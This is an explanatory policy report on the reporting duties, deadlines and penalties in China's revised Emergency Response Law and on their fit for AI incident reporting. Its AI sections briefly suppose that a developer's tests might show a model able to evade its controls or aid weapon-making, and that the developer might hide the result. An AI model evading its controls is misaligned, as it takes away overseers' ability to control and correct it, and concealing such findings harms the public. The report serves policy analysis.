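# Reporting duties in China's 2024 Emergency Response Law as a model for AI incident reporting

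## What is China's Emergency Response Law, and why was its reporting system revised?

China's Emergency Response Law (突发事件应对法) is the country's general statute on disasters, accidents, epidemics and public disorder. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, adopted it in August 2007 and rewrote it in June 2024. The law covers prevention, stockpiling, rescue and rebuilding. A fairly small part of it sets out who must report an actual or impending emergency, and to whom. The 2024 revision strengthened these reporting rules because the drafters had concluded that news of emergencies was not moving through the government quickly or accurately enough. Governments now face a similar problem with AI, where the first people to notice a danger may work for a private company.

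### One law for four kinds of emergency

The law grew out of the 2003 SARS outbreak. Work on it began that May, according to Hainan University's repost of an official publicity outline, *《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》宣传要点*. China already had 35 laws, 37 administrative regulations and 55 departmental rules that dealt with emergencies in some way, according to an official question-and-answer sheet on the law, Jilin University's *就《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》答问*. But responsibility was unclear, and the drafters wanted one statute for what all emergencies have in common.

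The definition of an emergency has stayed the same since 2007. Article 2 of the current text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious social harm and require emergency measures: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. The first three have four grades of severity, from "ordinary" to "especially serious".

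The Emergency Response Law is a general statute, so officials apply it only where more specific laws are silent. If the infectious diseases law has a rule on some point, for example, they follow that rule. This was less clear before the revision. Cao Yanlin (曹艳林), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that at the start of COVID-19 local governments struggled to work out which of the two laws applied, and mostly ended up using the infectious diseases law. Lawmakers revised that law in April 2025 and passed a separate law on public health emergencies in September 2025. The new law lets individuals report outside the usual hierarchy, according to The Standard's *Drawing on COVID lessons China passes law to improve emergency response*. A new kind of hazard with no specific law falls under the general law, provided it counts as an emergency.

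### From the county to the State Council

Local governments have most of the responsibility for handling emergencies. Article 4 of the original law describes a system based "chiefly" on "territorial jurisdiction", according to the National People's Congress' official translation, *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), and the revision keeps that principle. The county government is responsible for emergencies in its area. It must immediately act to contain the event and report to the government one level up. That is usually a city, followed by the province and then the State Council, China's cabinet, which the Premier heads. Townships and urban street offices, the level below the county, must assign staff to emergency work.

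Responsibility moves to higher levels of government as an emergency grows. If an emergency crosses the boundary between two counties, the government that oversees both takes charge. If a county cannot control the harm, it must tell its superiors, who then lead the response. The State Council directs the response to especially serious emergencies.

The people nearest an event usually know about it first, while the authority to act across a province or the whole country sits several levels higher. A province cannot warn its neighbours until a report reaches it, and officials at each level below may delay that report because the event still looks small, the evidence is thin, or the news reflects badly on them. Since 2007 the law has let a county bypass its immediate superior "when necessary", a practice known as skip-level reporting (越级上报). This helps when the city government is delaying a report,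 but does little when the county itself is, since the county decides whether to skip a level.

A second reporting line runs through government departments. A county health department belongs to the county government, but it also has counterparts in the city and provincial governments and a ministry-level body in Beijing. Except for public security incidents, the 2007 law required departments to share emergency information only with other departments at their own level. The revised Article 61 also requires them to report to the department above them.

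### The delay in Wuhan

The outbreak of COVID-19 showed that the reporting ladder could fail even with good technology. After SARS, China had built an online network through which clinicians could report diseases directly to the national level. Yet George Gao, the head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from social media on 30 December 2019, according to the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* Health authorities in Wuhan already had substantial clinical and genetic evidence by the turn of the year. But local disease control centres answered in practice to their local governments, and the authorities investigated or punished clinicians who passed on warnings. Changhao Wei (2025), in *April 2025*, an issue of a newsletter on China's legislature, writes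 that key people in the provincial health system either failed to report promptly to the central authorities or obstructed such reports. Yang also faults officials and experts for reading the evidence too narrowly, giving too much weight to a market as the source and too little to the chance that the virus was spreading between people. Faster reporting might well have passed the same misjudgment on to Beijing.

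### Four years of drafting

The legislature's Standing Committee responded on 29 April 2020 with a special programme of public health legislation. Its spokesperson said the pandemic had exposed "gaps" and "weaknesses", according to NPC Observer's *Translation* (2020). Cao Yin's *Report about public health to be reviewed* (2020), in China Daily, reported that this was the committee's first legislative plan for a single sector. Yang counts 17 laws that the plan marked for priority drafting or revision in 2020 and 2021, including the Emergency Response Law.

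The revision took much longer than that. The Ministry of Justice led a drafting group of 16 bodies, including the ministries responsible for emergency management, health and policing. The State Council's draft reached the Standing Committee in December 2021, but the committee did not take up a second draft until December 2023. It adopted the law on 28 June 2024, effective 1 November 2024. Yang suggests that the infectious diseases law stalled over the same years because China's handling of COVID-19 was still changing and the leadership was absorbed in its zero-COVID policy. The same reasons could plausibly explain the delay to the Emergency Response Law, though Yang's argument concerns the other law.

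The drafts differ in ways that bear on reporting. Changhao Wei (2024), in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*, set the two drafts and the final text side by side, which makes the changes easy to follow:

- The first draft kept the old duty on citizens and organisations to report emergencies that they learn of. The second draft referred instead to abnormal signs that an emergency *may* occur. The final text covers both.
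- Both drafts gave people a right to complain to *higher-level* governments about local officials who neglected their emergency duties. The final text refers only to the "relevant" governments and departments.
- The second draft narrowed the ban on spreading false information about emergencies to deliberate spreading, and the final text kept that change.
- Both drafts had an article placing emergency information that counts as a state or work secret under the secrecy rules. Lawmakers dropped the article, although the secrecy law itself still applies.

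### What the drafters said was wrong

The fullest official account of why the law was revised comes from Tang Yijun, then Minister of Justice, who presented the first draft on 20 December 2021. In his speech, later printed in the legislature's gazette (唐 (2024), in *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*), Tang named six problems with the existing law. The second was that the systems for reporting and publishing information were not good enough, which had made information moving up and down the government less timely and accurate. The other five concerned the command structure, supplies, response capacity, the role of social groups and the protection of people's rights.

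Tang proposed four remedies for the information problem. The state would set up a system for releasing information and for press coverage. It would introduce direct online reporting (网络直报), in which higher levels can read a report as soon as it is entered, and automatic rapid reporting (自动速报), in which instruments generate and send the report themselves. Tang said these two methods would open the channel for reporting to higher levels. The state would also strengthen emergency communications and broadcasting. Finally, the law would forbid anyone from obstructing people trying to report, or from instructing others to delay, falsify or conceal a report.

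Tang does not mention Wuhan in the speech, but credits the 2007 law with supporting the fight against COVID-19 and promises to write the successful lessons of that fight into the new text. This fits Yang's broader complaint that the leadership tried to repair institutions after the early failures but left alone the political incentives behind those failures. The complaint fits the fourth remedy less well, because the drafters would probably not have banned officials from telling subordinates to conceal things unless they thought that officials did so.

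The revision also requires governments to "guide" the news media as well as support them, and some observers saw this as its real purpose. Katja Drinhausen of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, told Reuters that the law "further monopolises state control over information flows" (Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024)). A government can want to hear bad news quickly and still want to decide when everyone else hears it. But if the press and social media are among the ways the centre (the Party leadership, the State Council and its ministries) learns what local officials have not reported, controlling them can leave it less informed. The head of China CDC learned of the Wuhan outbreak that way in December 2019.

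### What was old and what was new

Coverage of the revision tended not to distinguish old rules from new ones. For example, China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) presents the bans on delay, falsification, concealment and omission alongside the new ban on obstructing reports. It does not mention that the first four were already in Article 39 of the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (2007).

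| Provision | 2007 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on late, false, concealed and omitted reports (迟报、谎报、瞒报、漏报) | Yes (Art. 39) | Kept (Art. 61) |
| Skip-level reporting "when necessary" | Yes (Arts. 7, 43, 46) | Kept (Arts. 17, 64, 69) |
| Direct online or automatic rapid reporting | No | Required where conditions allow (Arts. 17, 64, 69) |
| Ban on instructing others to misreport, or obstructing their reports | No | Added (Art. 61) |
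| Departments report to the department above | Public security incidents only (Art. 46) | All emergencies (Art. 61) |
| What citizens and organisations must report | Emergencies they learn of (Art. 38) | Emergencies, and abnormal signs that one may occur (Art. 60) |
| Who connects to the government's emergency information systems | Other governments, specialist institutions, monitoring stations (Art. 37) | The same, plus "key enterprises" (Art. 59) |
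| System for complaints about neglect of emergency duties | No | Added, with a duty to keep complainants' details confidential (Art. 9) |

Under the old law, an official who delayed reporting an outbreak in 2019 or left out unfavorable details was already breaking the law. A missing ban on concealment therefore cannot explain what went wrong in Wuhan, and the revision mostly changes other parts of the reporting process. Direct online reporting is meant to prevent delays at each level. The new bans also cover superiors who pressure their subordinates, while the old wording covered only the person making the report.

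The new requirement to use direct online reporting applies only to local governments that "have the conditions" for it, which the law does not define. The new ban on instructing others to report late, report falsely or conceal information does not cover instructing them to omit it. Changhao Wei (2024) notes in *June 2024* that the changes apply to all four categories of emergency, even though COVID-19 prompted them. A flood or a factory explosion therefore now comes under the same reporting rules as an epidemic, except where a special law provides otherwise.

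### Why AI raises the same problem

Article 56 of the revised law lists AI, alongside cloud computing and big data, as a tool for handling emergencies, but the drafters do not list it as a source of them. Yet the problem they were trying to solve, that information known at the lowest level fails to reach the levels above, is more acute with AI. A developer, meaning a company or institute that trains AI models, may find in its own tests that a model can evade its controls or help someone build a weapon. This may happen months before release, when nobody outside the developer has used the model.

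Evidence of the Wuhan outbreak got out of the city in several ways. Laboratories in Guangzhou and Beijing had the virus's genetic sequence, experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen were watching the cases, and by mid-January 2020 infected travellers had reached Thailand and Japan. A worrying test result on an AI company's own servers may leave no such evidence outside the company. Unless the developer or one of its employees reports it, the county government may know as little as the central government.

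## Who must report what, to whom and how quickly?

In China, reports of an emergency should start with whoever is closest to it, reach the county, and then go to higher levels of government. The revised law sets out these reporting duties in ten articles. A few apply before anything has gone wrong, and these matter most for a hazard like AI. None of the ten articles gives a deadline in hours. Deadlines come from rules for particular sectors, such as the detailed ones for work safety.

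### Before anything has happened

Article 35 applies to every organisation (单位), which includes companies, schools, hospitals and research institutes. Each must regularly look for sources of danger, check its own precautions and fix hidden hazards. It must also promptly tell the local government or the relevant department which emergencies could occur within it and what precautions it has taken. Wei's comparison of the texts shows that the 2023 draft changed who had this duty from "legal persons and other organisations", the wording of the 2021 draft, to "all organisations".

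This is the earliest duty in the law, and it is close to what a regulator of a new technology would want, since a company would tell the government what could go wrong. But the report is due only "as prescribed" (按照规定), so another rule has to specify which organisations report, on what, and how often. Officials were still writing such rules for work safety in January 2026, when the Ministry of Emergency Management asked for comments on draft regulations on finding and fixing hidden hazards. An organisation in a field without such rules could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to file.

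Under Article 60, any citizen or organisation that finds an emergency, or abnormal conditions (异常情况) that may lead to one, must immediately tell the local government, the responsible department or a designated specialist institution. The first draft, like the 2007 law, covered only people who "learn of" (获悉) an emergency.

Suppose the pressure in a tank of liquid chlorine rises slowly on Monday, the tank leaks on Tuesday afternoon, and people fall ill that night. The old wording already covered the leak before anyone fell ill, because an event that *may* cause serious harm counts as an emergency. It did not clearly cover Monday's pressure reading, because nothing sudden had happened yet. The new wording does, so reporting can begin a day earlier.

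The new duty depends much more on judgment, though. The law does not define "abnormal" or specify how likely an emergency has to be. An engineer at the plant can judge a pressure reading better than a passer-by, because the engineer knows what the pressure should be and what happens if it keeps rising. The change of verb may also have narrowed the duty a little. Someone who hears about the reading from a colleague has learned of it, but has arguably not "found" (发现) anything. This may read too much into the wording, but the distinction could matter in a company where one team runs the tests and everyone else hears the results from them.

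### Information reporters and the people who take the call

Article 60 requires counties to set up a system of full-time or part-time information reporters (信息报告员) in residents' committees, villagers' committees and "relevant" organisations. Under Article 61, these reporters, specialist institutions and monitoring stations must promptly report what they find to the local government and its departments.

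The law does not specify how many reporters a county needs or which organisations are relevant. A set of Party and government opinions from September 2024, *关于进一步提升基层应急管理能力的意见*, mentions the reporters in a passage on monitoring networks for floods, mudslides, fires and workplace hazards. The drafters probably had in mind people such as villagers who watch hillsides. But a company could also be a relevant organisation, and a county could in principle ask for a reporter inside an AI laboratory. The laboratory would most likely employ that person, which is an obvious weakness.

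Whoever receives a report under Article 60 must immediately check it and deal with it. If the matter falls outside the recipient's duties, the recipient must immediately pass the report to the responsible body, which must then check it. The 2021 draft had no such rule. The 2023 draft added one that required recipients to act "promptly", and the final text tightened this to "immediately". The rule is useful because a resident who smells gas should not need to know which bureau handles gas. It would be even more useful for a hazard that no bureau is clearly responsible for, as long as some body eventually accepts the report.

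However, Article 60 does not itself require the recipient of a warning to tell anyone higher up. An official who checks the warning and decides it is unfounded can close the matter locally. The article also does not require the official to tell the person who reported it what happened, so an employee who reports an abnormal condition may never find out whether anyone looked into it. Article 9 does require a reply to people who complain that officials have neglected their emergency duties.

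### From the county upward

The duties become more specific after an incident. An organisation hit by a natural disaster, accident or public health incident must rescue people and contain the danger while reporting to the county government (Article 78). If a public security incident involves an organisation's own staff or stems from its own problems, the organisation must report "as prescribed" and send managers to the scene to calm people down.

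The county then reports to the level above (Article 17). The English version of the law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), requires the county to do this "without delay". Article 61 more generally requires local governments to send emergency information upward under state rules. The government leading the response must report to its superiors when it launches that response (Article 72). The 2021 draft did not include this last duty.

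Articles 62, 64 and 69 deal with emergencies that officials can foresee. Under Article 62, governments at county level and above must compile information on hidden hazards and monitoring data, consult experts if necessary, and assess how likely an emergency is and how bad it could be. If they think a "serious" or "especially serious" emergency (the top two of the four grades) may occur, they must immediately report to the government above them. They must also notify the departments above, the local garrison and any neighbouring areas at risk. Earlier drafts had governments analyse "early-warning information", which the final text changed to "monitoring information". This should bring the assessment forward, since monitoring data exist before anyone classifies them as a warning.

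Article 62 is the law's best provision for early warning, but the duty to report depends on the local government's own forecast of the event's grade. A county that expects an event to stay small has no duty under the article to tell anyone, and counties have reasons to make that forecast.

Article 64 instead applies when a foreseeable disaster, accident or public health incident is imminent or becoming more likely. The local government must then issue a public alert and report upward at the same time, which gives officials who do not want to alarm the public a reason to delay both. Article 69 requires a report upward both before and after a public security incident, but does not require a public alert.

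Article 83 lets governments and departments demand information from any citizen or organisation without waiting for a report. The recipient must supply it unless another law provides otherwise. The second draft limited this power to information officials need for their legal duties, and officials must keep what they receive confidential. The power covers information needed for "emergency handling and rescue" and appears in the chapter on responding to emergencies. A county that only suspects a problem would have a stronger legal basis in Article 33, which requires it to survey, register and inspect sources of danger in its area, but it would have to know that the source existed.

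| Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organisation (Art. 35) | Emergencies that may occur within it; its precautions | Local government or relevant department | Promptly, as prescribed |
| Any citizen or organisation (Art. 60) | An emergency, or abnormal conditions that may lead to one | Local government, responsible department or designated institution | Immediately |
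| Information reporters, specialist institutions, monitoring stations (Art. 61) | Emergency information | Local government and its departments | Promptly |
| Organisation struck by a disaster, accident or public health incident (Art. 78) | The event | County government | While rescue and containment begin |
| County government (Art. 17) | An emergency has occurred | Government one level up, or higher if necessary | Immediately |
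| Local governments (Art. 61) | Emergency information | Government above | Promptly, under state rules |
| Departments, county level and up (Art. 61) | Emergency information | Departments at the same level and the department above | Promptly |
| Local governments, county level and up (Art. 62) | They judge that a serious or especially serious emergency may occur | Government above; also departments above, garrison and areas at risk | Immediately |
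| Local governments, county level and up (Art. 64) | A foreseeable emergency is imminent or more likely | Government one level up, or higher if necessary; also garrison and areas at risk | At the same time as the public alert |
| Local governments and departments (Art. 69) | A public security incident is imminent or has occurred | Government and department one level up, or higher if necessary | Promptly, as prescribed |
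| Government leading the response (Art. 72) | It launches the response | Government above | No separate limit |
| Any citizen or organisation (Art. 83) | An official demand for information | Whoever made the demand | No separate limit |

### Where the hours are

There is a decent case for not setting a deadline in hours in a law like this one, because the same articles cover explosions, floods, riots and unexplained illnesses. An hour is plenty of time to report an explosion, but doctors who see a few unusual pneumonia cases may not agree for days that there is anything to report. However, "immediately" is hard to enforce, because an official who waits until evening can argue that the facts were unclear until then.

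The September 2024 opinions call for clear lower-level rules on who reports, what they report, by what procedure and within what time. They also make companies, schools, hospitals and villages responsible for reporting promptly.

The published text of the National Emergency Response Plan, *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, sets no hour limit for reports. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the plan in February 2025 to replace the framework of 2005. The state news agency Xinhua released only the plan's "main contents", so a part that is not public may contain a limit. The only figure in hours in the published text is for the first press conference, which officials should normally hold within 24 hours.

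The plan adds several things to the law. Reports must go to Party committees as well as to governments. Anyone who learns of an emergency should call 110, the police number, or use another channel, and local governments are to try out a single system for receiving all these reports. A report should cover the time and place, the source of the information, the type of event, the damage, the casualties, the likely course of events and the measures taken so far. The plan also lists what officials should monitor for early signs of trouble, from rainfall to AI safety. But its duty on the public uses the old verb, "learn of", and covers only emergencies. It does not repeat the duty to report abnormal conditions, which is the most forward-looking part of Article 60.

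The plan's most helpful addition is a requirement that officials immediately report any event that *may develop* into a serious or especially serious emergency, whatever its present grade. Governments use an event's grade to decide how far up to report it, which works badly for events that start small. Under the plan, two deaths from an unknown disease would qualify if officials thought the disease might spread. But this depends on their judgment, and some experts and officials in Wuhan did not think the disease there might spread.

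Sector rules do set limits in hours. Under a trial health protocol from 2023, provincial health authorities have two hours to tell the National Health Commission about a major emergency with five or more deaths or severe cases, according to Xinhua's *Chinese health authorities issue rules on reporting emergencies* (2023). The work safety rules set a time limit for nearly every step.

### A chemical leak by the clock

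Two documents set most of the timetable for industrial accidents. The State Council's 2007 regulations, *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*, cover accidents that injure people or cause direct economic loss. The national work safety regulator, whose role the Ministry of Emergency Management has since taken over, added more detailed measures in 2009, *生产安全事故信息报告和处置办法*. Chemical plants are also subject to a newer statute, which Xinhua's *China adopts hazardous chemicals safety law* (2026) reported would take effect on 1 May 2026. That law has a chapter on accident rescue, so a plant may have duties beyond those described here.

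How high a report must travel depends on the damage. An accident needs to meet only one of the thresholds in its row.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss (yuan) | Report must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council |
| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50–100 million | State Council |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10–50 million | Province |
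| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | City |

The 2009 measures also cover some incidents in which nobody is hurt, which they call "relatively serious incidents involving danger" (较大涉险事故). These include accidents that put ten people at risk, force the evacuation of 500 or threaten a power station or a chemical store. Pollution accidents fall outside the 2007 regulations, but the measures cover production accidents that badly pollute a river or farmland. Cities can set more detailed rules. In 2016, Panjin, an oil and chemical city in the north-east, used its own work safety reporting rules to make a large chemical leak reportable even if it only threatens homes, schools or hospitals.

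Suppose a valve fails at a chemical plant, causing a leak, and workers tell the manager at 14:00. The manager has one hour to report to the county work safety authority. After that, each level of government has two hours to pass the report to the next. Worse accidents also require faster reports by telephone. The table gives the reporting deadlines for three versions of the leak. In the first, nobody is hurt but the authorities evacuate 600 residents. In the second, twelve workers suffer acute poisoning, which counts as serious injury. In the third, ten people die.

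| Step | 600 evacuated | 12 poisoned | 10 dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to county | 15:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| Manager to province | – | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| County to province, by phone | – | 16:00 | 16:00 |
| Province to national regulator, by phone | – | – | 16:00 |
| National regulator to State Council duty office, by phone | – | – | 17:00 |
| County to city, step by step | 17:00 | 17:00 | 17:00 |
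| City to province, step by step | – | 19:00 | 19:00 |
| Province to national regulator, step by step | – | – | 21:00 |

In the worst case, the State Council's duty office should hear within three hours of the manager learning of the event. Ordinary level-by-level reporting would not reach even the national regulator until 21:00. In the mildest case, the report stops at the city level, unless officials decide that the event has had a major social impact, in which case the province also gets a phone call.

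Most of the time saved in the third case comes from requiring a private company to call the province directly when an accident is relatively serious or worse, in the same hour in which it calls the county. If the company complies, neither the county nor the city can delay the news. By contrast, the Emergency Response Law only *permits* a county to skip a level. If the company doesn't call the province, the county's own call is due by 16:00, and the State Council's duty office should hear by 18:00. After a very severe accident, the company may also call the national regulator directly, and in an urgent case workers at the scene may report to the authorities without going through their manager.

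Other rules make it harder to delay or withhold a report. A first phone call needs to give only the company's name, address and type of business, the time and place, and the number of casualties. If the facts are unclear, the reporter gives an outline and fills in the rest later, with at least one update a day, or two for the top two grades. At each level the work safety authority must also inform its own government, the police, the labour department, the trade union and the procuratorate (the state prosecutor). The plant must also report to the county government under Article 78, and the county to the city under Article 17, so many offices should have the report by early evening.

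But the one-hour limit starts only when the manager hears of the accident, and the workers are only required to report "immediately". If a night shift spends two hours trying to fix the valve before waking the manager, those two hours do not count toward the limit.

The bigger gap is in reporting before the leak. The 2009 measures apply only to accidents and dangerous incidents that have already happened. The rising pressure in the chlorine tank comes under Article 60, and perhaps Article 35, but neither document sets a deadline in hours for reporting it. This fits poorly with the State Council's plan for 2026–2030, which is to move toward "pre-emptive prevention", according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026). The gap is also a problem for anyone who wants to borrow the timetable for AI, because the thresholds are based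 on deaths, injuries, evacuations and financial losses, and a worrying test result on an unreleased model involves none of these.

Tips from outsiders also take longer to process. When a work safety authority receives one, it must immediately contact the company concerned or the authority one level down and have the facts checked. If there was an accident, the lower authority has five days to make a preliminary finding and two months to make the full one.

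## What happens to those who delay, falsify or conceal a report?

The Emergency Response Law bans misreporting by everyone who has to report, but it mostly punishes officials, and only when their misreporting causes damage. The law does not penalize a company for hiding a danger. Work safety law covers much of that gap for a coal mine or a chemical plant, but probably not for an AI developer with a worrying test result.

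### Four faults, and causing them in others

The second paragraph of Article 61 of the revised law applies to the "relevant organisations and personnel" who report emergencies, so it covers companies as well as officials. Their reports must be prompt, objective and true. The law does not define the four faults it bans, but the ordinary meanings are fairly clear:

- A **late** report (迟报) arrives after its deadline. If the manager of a leaking chemical plant has to call the county by 15:00 and calls at 18:00, the report is late.
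- A **false** report (谎报) gives facts that the reporter knows to be wrong. In July 2014 a gas explosion killed three people at the Mingshan mine in Jiangxi province. The company reported carbon monoxide poisoning with two deaths, according to China Daily's *China reports cover-ups in coal mine accidents* (2014).
- A **concealed** report (瞒报) is one that somebody deliberately never makes. In the same month, the owner of the Xingcheng mine in Heilongjiang province hid a roof collapse that killed eight miners, until members of the public told regulators.
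- An **omitted** report (漏报) leaves out an event or a fact, usually through carelessness. For example, a county office might report a chlorine leak but forget to mention that the gas drifted over a school.

The death toll helps determine how far up a report must go, so leaving out even one death can keep it from reaching higher officials. The Mingshan explosion killed three people, which made it a "relatively serious" accident that had to be reported to the province. With two deaths it would have been "ordinary", and the report could have stopped at the city.

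Article 61 also bans instructing others to misreport. The Chinese verb, 授意, covers hints as well as orders, which is sensible because few officials would put such an order in writing. In 2005, for example, a gas explosion killed 36 people at the Jiajiabao mine in Shanxi province. The mine reported 19 deaths, and its owner hid the other 17 bodies in Inner Mongolia. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) reports that the director of the coal industry bureau planned this with the mine's chief engineer and a deputy director of the mine rescue team, and that two county leaders approved it. A ban on false reports would cover whoever filed the figure of 19, but the ban on instructing others would also cover the county leaders, who may never have signed anything.

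The lack of a ban on instructing others to *omit* information is probably a smaller gap than it looks, because nobody can order a careless omission, and an official who tells a subordinate to leave out a fact is telling them to conceal it.

Finally, Article 61 bans obstructing other people's reports. The ban would cover a hospital manager who stops a doctor from calling the local disease control centre. It may not cover punishing a doctor for warning colleagues, as happened in Wuhan, because a message to colleagues is not a report to the government.

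### Officials: a sanction only if there was damage

Article 95 sets the penalties for local governments and government departments. If they fail to do their duties, or do them improperly, the agency above them orders them to correct the failure. For nine kinds of failure, the officials responsible also face a disciplinary sanction (处分), which can range from a warning to dismissal.

Misreporting is one of the nine, along with instructing others to misreport and obstructing their reports. But the sanction applies only if the misreporting "caused consequences" (造成后果), which the law does not define. Wei's comparison of the texts shows that this condition was in the draft from 2021 onward. Several of the other failures have no such condition. Under this article, an official who is slow to return a requisitioned truck can therefore be sanctioned without proof of harm, but one who hides an outbreak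 that then dies out by itself cannot be sanctioned. Party discipline, which is a separate system, might still apply to that official.

The condition in Article 95 is a particular problem for early warnings, because most of them come to nothing. Suppose ten counties each hide one abnormal reading, and only one reading is followed by a disaster. Article 95 sanctions only the officials in that county. But the central government needed all ten reports, because nobody could have known in advance which one mattered.

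There is a reasonable case for sanctioning only failures that have consequences, though. The duty to report is broad and vague, and sanctioning every late or incomplete message would punish many honest mistakes. It might also lead officials to pass everything upward, which would make the important reports harder to find. The law applies the consequences condition to late, omitted, false and concealed reports alike. A compromise would be to keep it for late and omitted reports but drop it for false and concealed ones, which are deliberate.

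Lawmakers made Article 95 more flexible in June 2024. Earlier drafts had based the sanction on "the circumstances", but the final text requires whoever imposes it to weigh the emergency's cause and consequences, how the official handled it and how far the official was at fault. According to the committee report on this change, printed in the same gazette as Tang's speech, some legislators, departments and local governments had argued that the penalty should fit the fault because emergencies are often urgent. They thought this would encourage officials to take responsibility when they have to decide on the spot.

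This argument works well for an official who evacuates the wrong street but less well for one who conceals an incident, because concealment seldom requires a split-second decision. Still, the change could help officials who report honestly. An official who misjudged a disease for two days and then reported everything could ask for leniency, because "handling" plausibly includes reporting. But the article does not promise a lighter sanction for a prompt report, so an official deciding whether to report cannot count on one.

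### Companies: fines for the accident

Article 96 covers organisations, including companies. The local authorities order the organisation to stop operating, suspend or revoke its licences, and fine it 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. If the circumstances are especially serious, the fine is 200,000 to 1 million yuan. These penalties apply to four failures:

- not taking the required precautions, so that a "relatively serious" or worse emergency occurs;
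- not promptly removing a hazard that the organisation has already found, with the same result;
- not maintaining emergency supplies and equipment, so that such an emergency occurs or an emergency does more harm;
- not promptly organising a rescue, with serious consequences.

Concealment is not one of the four failures that Article 96 penalises. A company that hides an explosion may well have committed one of the four too, but the penalty would then be for the explosion or the slow rescue. If a company finds a hazard, tells nobody and no accident follows, it faces no penalty under Article 96. The second failure also covers only hazards that the organisation has "already found", which gives an unscrupulous company a reason not to look very hard. Article 35 requires every organisation to look for hazards, but Article 96 has no separate penalty for failing to.

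The revision did raise the maximum fine fivefold, as Lee and Wang noted in the Reuters report *China tightens law on handling disasters including information flows*, but the first draft, from 2021, was much harsher. Wei's comparison shows that it set a *minimum* fine of 1 million yuan and no maximum. The 2023 draft cut this to the present range. Even the present maximum would be trivial for a large AI developer, but an order to stop operating would be serious.

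### Can other rules punish a company's silence?

If another law sets a heavier penalty for the same failures, that law applies instead of Article 96. Several other provisions could also apply to a company that hides something. The table compares a mine that hides deaths with an AI developer whose tests show that an unreleased model is dangerous.

| Rule | What it covers | Mine that hides deaths | Developer that hides the test result |
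|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 98 | Disobeying lawful orders or not cooperating with official measures | Only if officials have already acted | Only if officials have already acted |
| Art. 100 | Civil liability for damage caused by breaking the law | Yes, if hiding the accident made the damage worse | Only after damage |
| Art. 102 | Refers cases to public order and criminal law | Yes, through the Criminal Law | Only if another law makes the silence an offence |
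| Criminal Law, Art. 139-1 | Not reporting a safety accident, or reporting it falsely | Yes | Probably not |
| Work safety fines | Work safety accidents and violations | Yes | Probably not |

Article 98 is the most promising of the Emergency Response Law's own provisions, because a company that refused a demand for information under Article 83 would arguably be failing to cooperate. However, officials have to know enough to make the demand. The first response to a refusal is only an order to comply, and administrative penalties follow only if the refusal has serious consequences. The 2021 draft would have added a formal warning from the start, but the next draft dropped the warning. Public employees who are directly responsible also face disciplinary sanctions, which could matter for a state research institute that trains AI models but not for most private developers.

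Article 102 imposes criminal liability only for conduct that other laws already make a crime. Lawmakers added one such crime in 2006 that fits mine owners well. According to Yang and colleagues, a responsible person who fails to report a safety accident, or reports it falsely, faces up to three years in prison, or up to seven in extreme cases.

Work safety rules add large fines. In 2015, a company that covered up an accident could be fined 500,000 yuan if it was "ordinary" and up to 20 million if it was "especially serious". The people responsible could lose a full year's income. The Ministry of Emergency Management has since replaced those rules, so the present amounts may differ. Under the Work Safety Law, a company responsible for an ordinary accident is fined 300,000 to 1 million yuan for the accident alone, according to a notice from Chongqing's emergency management bureau. Even the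 minimum is higher than the 200,000 yuan maximum for Article 96's standard fine.

The ministry's 2024 rules on fines apply to "production and business units" responsible for a work safety accident, and its 2026 penalty measures apply to units that break work safety rules in the course of business. An AI company is probably such a unit, so if a fire in its data centre killed a technician and the company hid the death, regulators could fine it like any other employer. But a test result is not an accident, so these rules would not cover a company that hid one. Article 139-1 would not cover it either, because it applies only after an accident has happened.

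A developer that hides a dangerous test result breaks Article 60 if the result counts as an abnormal condition that may lead to an emergency, and arguably breaks Article 61 as well. But no penalty clearly applies until something goes wrong. Even then, the penalty under Article 96 would be for poor precautions or for leaving a known hazard in place, rather than for hiding the result. Rules written for AI might fill some of this gap.

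### The death ceilings

The best-known evidence on whether closing the gap would lead to more honest reports comes from a Chinese programme that punished officials for bad outcomes. In 2004 China set a national target of reducing workplace deaths by about 10% a year and divided it among the provinces, giving each a "death ceiling". Provincial leaders could still hope for promotion if deaths stayed within the ceiling, but probably not if they exceeded it by even one death.

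In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), the economist Raymond Fisman explains how he and Yongxiang Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so that a ratio above one meant the province had missed its target. If the provinces had reported honestly, some should have landed slightly above one and others slightly below. Instead, a large number had a ratio of exactly one or just under it. This pattern was absent from the figures up to the third quarter and appeared only in the year-end totals, which determined whether a province had met its target.

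Fisman and Wang think it highly likely that officials manipulated the numbers. A province could stay under the limit honestly, for example by shutting its mines in December, but that would rarely leave the count so close to the limit. They do not claim that deaths went unreported. Officials could instead have, for example, put some deaths in another category. Fisman compares this to stories of Chicago police reclassifying homicides as natural deaths.

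Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the targets required. It is hard to know how much of this fall was real, but some of it probably was. Fisman's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* reports that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers elsewhere. The difference was smaller in provinces where regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. This suggests that the targets made some regulators stricter with well-connected firms, unless officials in those provinces were better at hiding deaths.

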